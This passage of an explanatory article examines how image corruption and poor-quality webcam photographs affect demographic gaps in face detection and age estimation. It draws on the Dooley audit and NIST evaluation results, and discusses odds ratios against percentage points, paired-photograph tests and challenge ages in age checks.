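Corruption sometimes corrects a mistake, so the share of labels it changes can differ from the rise in the error rate. Suppose corruption turns 12% of men's gender labels from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, while for women the figures are 11% and 1%. The label changes for 14% of men and 12% of women, but the error rate rises by ten points for both.

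### Bright and dim photographs

The audit does include product terms for lighting in its analysis of face detection on Casual Conversations. Dooley and colleagues write that disparities generally decrease in dim light. The odds ratio for people aged 45 to 64 relative to those aged 19 to 45 is 1.150 in bright frames and 1.078 in dim ones.

The paper does not give these gaps in percentage points, but they can be calculated from the odds in its tables. For people aged 19 to 45 in bright light, the odds of an error are 0.085, which is an error rate of 7.8%. Multiplying those odds by 1.150 and converting the result gives an error rate of 8.9% for the older group. In dim light, the younger group's odds are 0.160, an error rate of 13.8%, and multiplying by 1.078 gives 14.7% for the older group. The table shows the same calculation for the other comparisons.

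| Comparison | Odds ratio, bright | Odds ratio, dim | Gap in points, bright | Gap in points, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45–64 relative to 19–45 | 1.150 | 1.078 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Aged 65+ relative to 19–45 | 1.284 | 1.179 | 2.01 | 2.07 |
| Men relative to women | 1.126 | 1.060 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Darker relative to lighter skin | 1.083 | 1.027 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The first odds ratio moves about halfway to 1, but the gap in points shrinks by only a seventh. For people aged 65 and over, the odds ratio falls while the gap in points barely changes. The gap for skin type shrinks the most on both scales. Its odds ratio moves about two-thirds of the way to 1, and its gap in points falls by about half.

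None of these changes is well established. Their published t-values are between −7.8 and −9.6, but each photograph supplies 225 of the rows. If rows from the same photograph have a correlation of 0.3, the t-values shrink to about −1, and even with a correlation of 0.1, most of them are not significant. The data include only 405 dim frames of people aged 65 and over, far too few to distinguish a gap of 2.01 points from one of 2.07.

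In the 2022 follow-up, which used average precision, Dooley and colleagues report that the difference between darker- and lighter-skinned people falls to zero in dim light. This result does not depend on the choice of measure, because a gap of zero is zero on any scale. But it comes from the same photographs, so it is not independent confirmation.

These regressions use only corrupted images, and the bright and dim frames are different photographs. They show how the effect of corruption varies with the original lighting, but not whether poor lighting by itself creates a gap.

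### When everyone fails

Severe corruption can make a gap disappear because the service stops working for everybody. If a gender classifier guesses at random, its error rate approaches 50% for men and women. If the service finds almost no faces and the auditor counts missed faces as errors, both rates approach 100%. In that case, if the labelling gap among detected faces is ten points and corruption makes the service miss 90% of faces in each group, the overall gap is only one point.

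Corruption can also do the opposite, if a classifier labels every unreadable face "female".

In the next invented example, the service fails slightly earlier on older people's photographs as the corruption gets worse:

| Severity | Younger people's error rate | Older people's error rate | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2.02 |
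| 2 | 5% | 9% | 4 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 20% | 32% | 12 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 60% | 72% | 12 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 95% | 97% | 2 | 1.70 |
| Average of 1–5 | 36.2% | 42.4% | 6.2 | 1.30 |

The gap in points is small at both ends and large in the middle. An average of 6.2 describes none of the five severities well, and it depends on how many of them fall in the middle range. A service that fails almost completely at severity 1 would have a smaller average gap and could look fairer than a better service.

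Mixing mild and severe corruption also pulls the odds ratio towards 1, as in the audit's regressions. Here the ratio is at least 1.70 at every severity but 1.30 for the averages, so comparing 2.01 on clean images with 1.30 on corrupted ones would greatly exaggerate the fall.

*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (Gotthardt and Steglich, 2026) describes the same difficulty in models of friendship networks. A coefficient's effect on probabilities depends partly on how much variation the model leaves unexplained, so comparing coefficients directly is usually inappropriate. This matters when comparing clean images with a pooled set of corrupted ones, because severity varies a great deal in the pooled set and not at all in the clean images.

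The audit's data already record the severity of each image, so the regression could include it:

log[ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] = β₀ + β(group) + β(corruption and severity) + β(group × severity)

The third term needs a separate value for each of the 75 combinations, because level 3 fog and level 3 blur are not equally damaging. Clean images count as severity zero, except in the face-count analysis, which must exclude them because they never contain errors. The last term lets the odds ratio differ at each severity. The analyst can then convert the results into percentage points.

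Another approach is to compare the severity at which each group reaches the same error rate. In the table, the error rate reaches 20% at severity 3 for younger people and at about 2.5 for older people, if it rises evenly between levels. This comparison avoids the compression at the top, although the five levels are not equal steps on any natural scale.

### A direct test on paired photographs

Every corrupted image in the audit has a clean original, so an auditor can measure the effect of corruption on each photograph separately:

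1. Score the clean image against the true label: 0 if the service is right and 1 if it is wrong.
2. Score the 75 corrupted versions in the same way and average them.
3. Subtract the clean score from the corrupted average.
4. Average these differences over all of a person's photographs, so that each person contributes one number.
5. Subtract one group's average from the other's.

If a service is right about a clean photograph and wrong about 15 of its 75 corrupted versions, its error rate is 20 percentage points higher on the corrupted versions. If it is wrong about the clean photograph and 60 of the 75 corrupted versions, its error rate is 20 points lower on the corrupted versions, because it got 15 of them right. For a person with both photographs, the average difference would be zero.

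The standard error of the result is

standard error = √( *s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂ )

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *s* is the standard deviation of their scores. In the first example, the average would be 18 points for men and 11 for women, a robustness gap of seven. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval would run from 4.4 to 9.6. Corruption clearly added more errors for men.

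A logistic regression with a product term would be much less conclusive on the same data. If there is one photograph per person, the ratio of odds ratios would be 0.91, with an interval from about 0.4 to 2.0. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the clean odds ratio, which is based on only 20 errors on men and 10 on women, so adding more corrupted versions would hardly narrow the interval.

An auditor can still get the answer in percentage points from the regression by predicting the four error rates and subtracting one group's increase from the other's. With no other variables in the model and one photograph per person, this gives exactly the same seven points as the paired test. Resampling people, with each person's images kept together, gives a confidence interval. The regression is more useful when the auditor also wants to adjust for lighting or estimate the effect of each corruption.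 For a simple comparison of two groups, the paired test needs fewer assumptions and is easier to explain.

Because error rates cannot exceed 100%, the test can also understate the effect of corruption on a group whose error rate is already high. If a service fails on 40% of one group's clean photographs, corruption can add at most 60 percentage points to that group's error rate. Reporting the clean error rates and repeating the test at each corruption severity would reveal this problem.

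The test also needs true labels. The audit's datasets have labels for gender, so the test could be run on Amazon's gender estimates without sending more images to the service. Testing face detection would need boxes drawn around the real faces, and the researchers have those boxes for only 772 photographs.

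## Whether the gaps appear on real photographs and in current systems

Gaps on computer-generated fog and noise matter in practice only if similar gaps appear in real photographs of poor quality. The best evidence comes from the US standards agency NIST, which tests age estimation, but not gender estimation, on millions of real photographs of varying quality. NIST's report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), first covered six algorithms, and the August 2025 edition covers 33.

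### Age checks and the challenge age

Laws that require websites to check ages have given these programs a much larger role. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in January 2025 the British regulator Ofcom listed facial age estimation among the methods that can be highly effective under the Online Safety Act, and ruled out simply asking users their age. Hanaoka and colleagues list seven US states with age-verification laws, including Texas, Utah and Virginia.

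Because the estimates are imprecise, a service usually sets a "challenge age" above the legal limit. Where the limit is 18, the challenge age is commonly 25, and anyone who looks younger than that must prove their age in another way, such as with an identity document. Raising the challenge age reduces the number of minors wrongly let through but increases the number of adults wrongly challenged. For the newest Yoti algorithm in the August 2025 edition, raising it from 25 to 31 cuts NIST's weighted share of minors who pass from 1.6% to 0.1%, but increases the share of adults challenged from 9.2% to 21.6%.

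### Four collections of government photographs

NIST runs every algorithm on its own computers, using about 11.5 million photographs from four sources:

| Collection | Photographs | People | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.25 million | 5.74 million | At US consular offices in Mexico; a minority are photographs of paper prints |
| Mugshot | 1.48 million | 1.48 million | After arrests in the US, with standard equipment |
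| Application | 1.05 million | 0.80 million | At US immigration offices, with dedicated lighting, a plain background and no glasses |
| Border | 2.72 million | 0.63 million | With a webcam that an immigration officer points at the traveller |

The border photographs are the low-quality ones, because officers take them in a hurry with cheap cameras. Heads are often turned or tilted, and a bright background can leave the face too dark. The eyes are 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 69 in the visa photographs. The application photographs, called office photographs below, are the natural ones to compare them with.

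Even on the border photographs, the algorithms rarely fail to give an estimate. For people aged 18 to 24, Jumio's algorithm fails on 4.3% of the photographs and the others on at most 0.2%. Corruption changed the face count far more often in the 2021 audit by Dooley and colleagues, where the lowest average error rate was 7%. The comparison is loose because the programs differ and NIST left out border photographs in which a face-recognition program found more than one face. But it suggests that when a person is looking at a camera, missed faces are a minor problem and errors in the estimate matter more.

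### How much error rises on webcam photographs

For people aged 18 to 24, the mean absolute error of Jumio's algorithm is 3.4 years on office photographs and 5.6 years on border photographs. For the newer of two Innovatrics algorithms, it rises only from 2.3 to 2.4 years. Error is higher on the poorer border photographs for 22 of the 33 algorithms, lower for nine and the same for two.

NIST also publishes the errors by sex and age band. The table averages them over the 33 algorithms, which is a calculation from the published figures:

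| Group | Office error (years) | Border error (years) | Increase (years) | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–30 | 3.38 | 3.80 | 0.4 | 13 |
| Men 18–30 | 3.08 | 3.45 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Women 31–50 | 4.45 | 5.39 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Men 31–50 | 3.68 | 4.19 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Women 51–80 | 5.16 | 6.52 | 1.4 | 26 |
| Men 51–80 | 4.64 | 5.45 | 0.8 | 18 |

Age estimates have larger errors for older people even on good photographs, which Hanaoka and colleagues attribute to wide variation in how faces age. But error also rises more for older people on border photographs, both in years and as a percentage. The rise is larger at ages 51 to 80 than at 18 to 30 for 26 of the 33 algorithms among women and for 21 among men. This is the closest thing in the NIST results to a robustness gap on real photographs, and the face-detection audits found an age gap in the same direction.

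The 2021 audit found slightly more face-detection errors on men, whereas here age-estimation error rises more for women, at least over the age of 30. The two results don't contradict each other, because detecting a face and estimating its age are different tasks. But they show that an auditor can't assume both tasks will have more errors on the same group.

These averages use all the photographs in each collection, so the travellers and the immigration applicants may be different people. Glasses may also explain part of the age gap. Nobody wears them in the office photographs, but some travellers wear them in the border photographs, and older people are more likely to need them.

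### The same people in both kinds of photograph

Differences between the two populations matter less when each person serves as their own comparison. Hanaoka and colleagues do this for people aged 14 to 36 who appear in both collections, with photographs taken no more than two years apart:

1. For each photograph, subtract the person's true age from the estimate.
2. Subtract the office result from the border result.
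3. Report the median of these differences, and the share of people for whom the difference is negative, separately for each sex and region of birth.

One Dermalog algorithm judges women born in East Africa to be older, relative to their true age, in the border photograph by a median of 3.9 years, although for 24% of the women the difference goes the other way.

NIST describes a positive difference as a larger error, but this comparison only measures whether estimates shift up or down, as does the age regression in the 2021 audit. An estimate that is three years too low in the office and exactly right at the border gives a difference of +3, even though it became more accurate.

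Unissey's algorithm illustrates the distinction. Its age estimates are typically 1.3 to 2.8 years lower on border photographs than on office ones, depending on the group, and NIST reports that its error is generally lower on them too. Lower estimates help to keep minors out. The algorithm passes 8.0% of boys aged 14 to 17 as 25 or over on border photographs, compared with 10.7% on office ones. But for women aged 51 to 80, its average error is 8.4 years on border photographs and 6.1 on office ones.

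Poor photographs sometimes shift age estimates differently for men and women. Judging by the order of NIST's charts, the median shift with Youverse's algorithm is upwards for men from all six regions, by 0.8 to 4.0 years, but for women it is upwards in three regions and downwards in the other three.

The strongest design in the NIST report includes nobody over 36, and its charts do not separate people by age. It therefore can't be used to test the report's most interesting result, the larger increase in error among people over 50.

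### Minors who pass as 25 or over

For an age check, the average error matters less than the number of large overestimates. The next table gives the percentage of 14- to 17-year-olds whom an algorithm judges to be at least 25:

| Algorithm | Boys, office | Boys, border | Girls, office | Girls, border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Incode (000) | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 17.7 |
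| Jumio (000) | 2.1 | 22.9 | 8.8 | 42.9 |
| Neurotechnology (000) | 24.8 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| Youverse (000) | 2.6 | 24.8 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| Average of all 33 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 13.2 |

Girls pass more often than boys for 30 of the 33 algorithms with office photographs, and for 25 with border photographs. The order reverses for several algorithms, including Youverse, whose reversal fits the upward shift for men in the paired comparison.

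On poor photographs, the average gap between girls and boys grows from about three percentage points to about four, but the direction of the change varies by algorithm. Relative to boys, the pass rate for girls rises for 18 algorithms, falls for 14 and stays the same for one. Most of these algorithms pass girls and boys at different rates, and poor photographs can change the gap a great deal.

In Incode's figures, the gap between girls and boys widens from 2.7 to 11.2 percentage points but narrows in odds, with the odds ratio for girls relative to boys falling from about 5.7 to 3.1.

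The median shift can be small even when extreme errors become much more common. For Jumio's algorithm, the median shift in the paired comparison is at most 2.5 years for any sex and region, yet the share of boys who pass is about 11 times as high with border photographs.

The mix of ages could distort these comparisons, since a 17-year-old is far more likely to pass for 25 than a 14-year-old. For one algorithm from the American company ROC, the rate is 2.0% at age 14 and 10.3% at 17. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that their samples are not balanced by age and sex. But the Incode gap remains when only 17-year-olds are compared. In office photographs, 11% of East African girls that age pass, compared with 2% of boys. The differences are similar among East Asians (5% of girls and 0.6% of boys) and East Europeans (7% and 0.3%).

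### What the plus-or-minus figures mean

NIST prints a margin beside many of these rates, such as 0.11 ± 0.03 for the East African girls. The margins look like 95% bootstrap intervals, the method NIST gives for the error bars in its charts on glasses. The evidence is in the smallest rates, such as 0.003 ± 0.003, 0.006 ± 0.006, 0.008 ± 0.008 and 0.011 ± 0.008 for 17-year-old boys from Eastern Europe. One, two, three and four errors in about 350 photographs would give these values if the margin is the distance from the measured rate down to the lower end of the interval. An ordinary standard error would be about 0.004 for two errors, not 0.006.

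On that reading, the interval runs from about 8% to 14% for the East African girls and from about 1% to 3% for the boys. These intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some entries are 0.000 ± 0.000. If an algorithm makes no errors on 350 photographs, every resample of them is also error-free, so the estimated uncertainty is zero even though the true error rate could be close to 1%.

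The margins of error cover only chance differences in which photographs were sampled. They don't account for the possibility that one group has worse photographs, or that people who apply to immigration offices differ from people who visit a website. A narrow margin also doesn't make a difference important. Innovatrics' increase of 0.1 years at ages 18 to 24 would be about 13 standard errors if the photographs were independent, but it is only about five weeks.

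### Natural faults and artificial ones

An artificial corruption changes only one thing about a photograph, so if the estimate changes, the corruption caused it. A border photograph differs from an office one in resolution, head angle, lighting, compression and sometimes glasses. Border photographs are much closer to what a real service receives, but with them it is much harder to tell which of these differences changed the estimate.

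Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST state that they have not related age error to measurements of sharpness, exposure or head angle, and that they lack the resources to explore every aspect of image quality. Their results can show that a gap is larger on webcam photographs, but not whether blur, darkness or a turned head is the cause.

In its 2014 test, NIST found that algorithms tended to overestimate ages in poor-quality webcam photographs. It had no clear explanation, but suggested that the cause might be the people in those photographs rather than the image quality.

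The fifteen standard corruptions overlap only partly with the faults of the border photographs. Pixelation, compression, contrast and brightness clearly correspond to faults in those photographs. None of the corruptions reproduces a change in head angle, because adding noise to a finished picture can't convincingly turn a head. Snow and frost rarely affect photographs taken at an immigration desk. Averaging over all fifteen corruptions and five severities gives each the same weight, however rarely it occurs in practice.

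Glasses are the only factor that NIST isolates on real border photographs. It compared 16,677 pairs of photographs of 9,181 travellers aged 14 to 36, each pair showing the same person with and without glasses. Two of the first six algorithms overestimated age more when people of either sex wore glasses, while ROC's did the opposite. Yoti's overestimated more with glasses only for women, so glasses can produce a gap between women and men that would be absent if nobody wore them.

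Age estimates also vary between photographs with no obvious defects. The artist Noah Kalina has taken a self-portrait every day since 2000, holding the camera in the same way, and NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 of them. From one day to the next, his estimated age changed by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 years, depending on the algorithm. His hair, clothes, room and lighting varied between photographs. Photographs of one man can't show a gap between groups, but a test of artificial corruption should compare its effect with this ordinary variation. A corruption that moves an estimate by half a year may have less effect than a change of room.

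Researchers can also study real faults one at a time. Resolution is a good candidate, because age estimators crop and resize the face before they analyse it. *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025) explains that this step determines which details survive, and that how well it works depends heavily on the quality of the original. Low resolution might hide the fine wrinkles that distinguish a 70-year-old from a 55-year-old but have little effect on the estimate for a 20-year-old. That would fit the larger increase in error among older people, but it is an untested guess. NIST's pages for individual algorithms, such as *daon_001* (2026), now have a section on image resolution as well as sections on sex and region of birth. Breaking down the resolution results by group, with a separate curve for each, would be a direct test.

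### Whether newer algorithms have smaller gaps

Average error and demographic disparities are both falling among the newest entries, according to *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a Biometric Update article on NIST's edition of 15 May 2026. Its examples mostly concern error within one group. Cognitec reduced its error for East African women, and Innovatrics brought its error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. Age estimators have often served these groups badly, so the improvements matter. But they don't establish that the gaps between groups have shrunk, because the article doesn't compare those gaps before and after.

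One of its figures shows the opposite pattern. A new algorithm from Entrust has a false negative rate, which in this test means wrongly challenging an adult, of 6.0% for women and more than twice that, 12.8%, for men. Biometric Update describes these as the lowest and second-lowest rates so far.

The article also reports that Dermalog's newest algorithm has the lowest false positive rate with a challenge age of 25, at 1.7% plus or minus 1.0. This must be a different measure from the weighted rate for office photographs in the August 2025 edition, where Regula's algorithm already had 0.3%, so these figures don't give a valid comparison of the two editions.

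The August 2025 edition allows a better check, because 11 developers had submitted more than one version. On office photographs, the gap between the percentages of girls and boys who pass as 25 or over is smaller in the newest version than in the oldest for nine of the 11 developers. On border photographs, it is smaller for only six. Yoti's gap fell from 7.8 to 4.8 points on office photographs but rose from 9.3 to 12.0 on border photographs. Several of the other changes are tiny, and 11 developers is a small sample, but these results are a reason to doubt that progress on good photographs carries over to bad ones.

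NIST updated its results again on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking of algorithms still changes with demographics, image resolution and the challenge age. A buyer who wants a small gap between groups on phone photographs therefore can't assume the top-ranked algorithm overall will have one.

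None of this repeats the 2021 audit on current services. The August 2025 edition includes 20 developers, but not Amazon, Microsoft or Google. NIST tests dedicated age estimators, not general vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture. Developers volunteer their algorithms, which are prototypes and may differ from the products they sell. NIST also uses still photographs, whereas a real age check may let someone move into better light and try again. If older people or women need more attempts, the check will take them longer, and a test on single photographs does not measure that delay.
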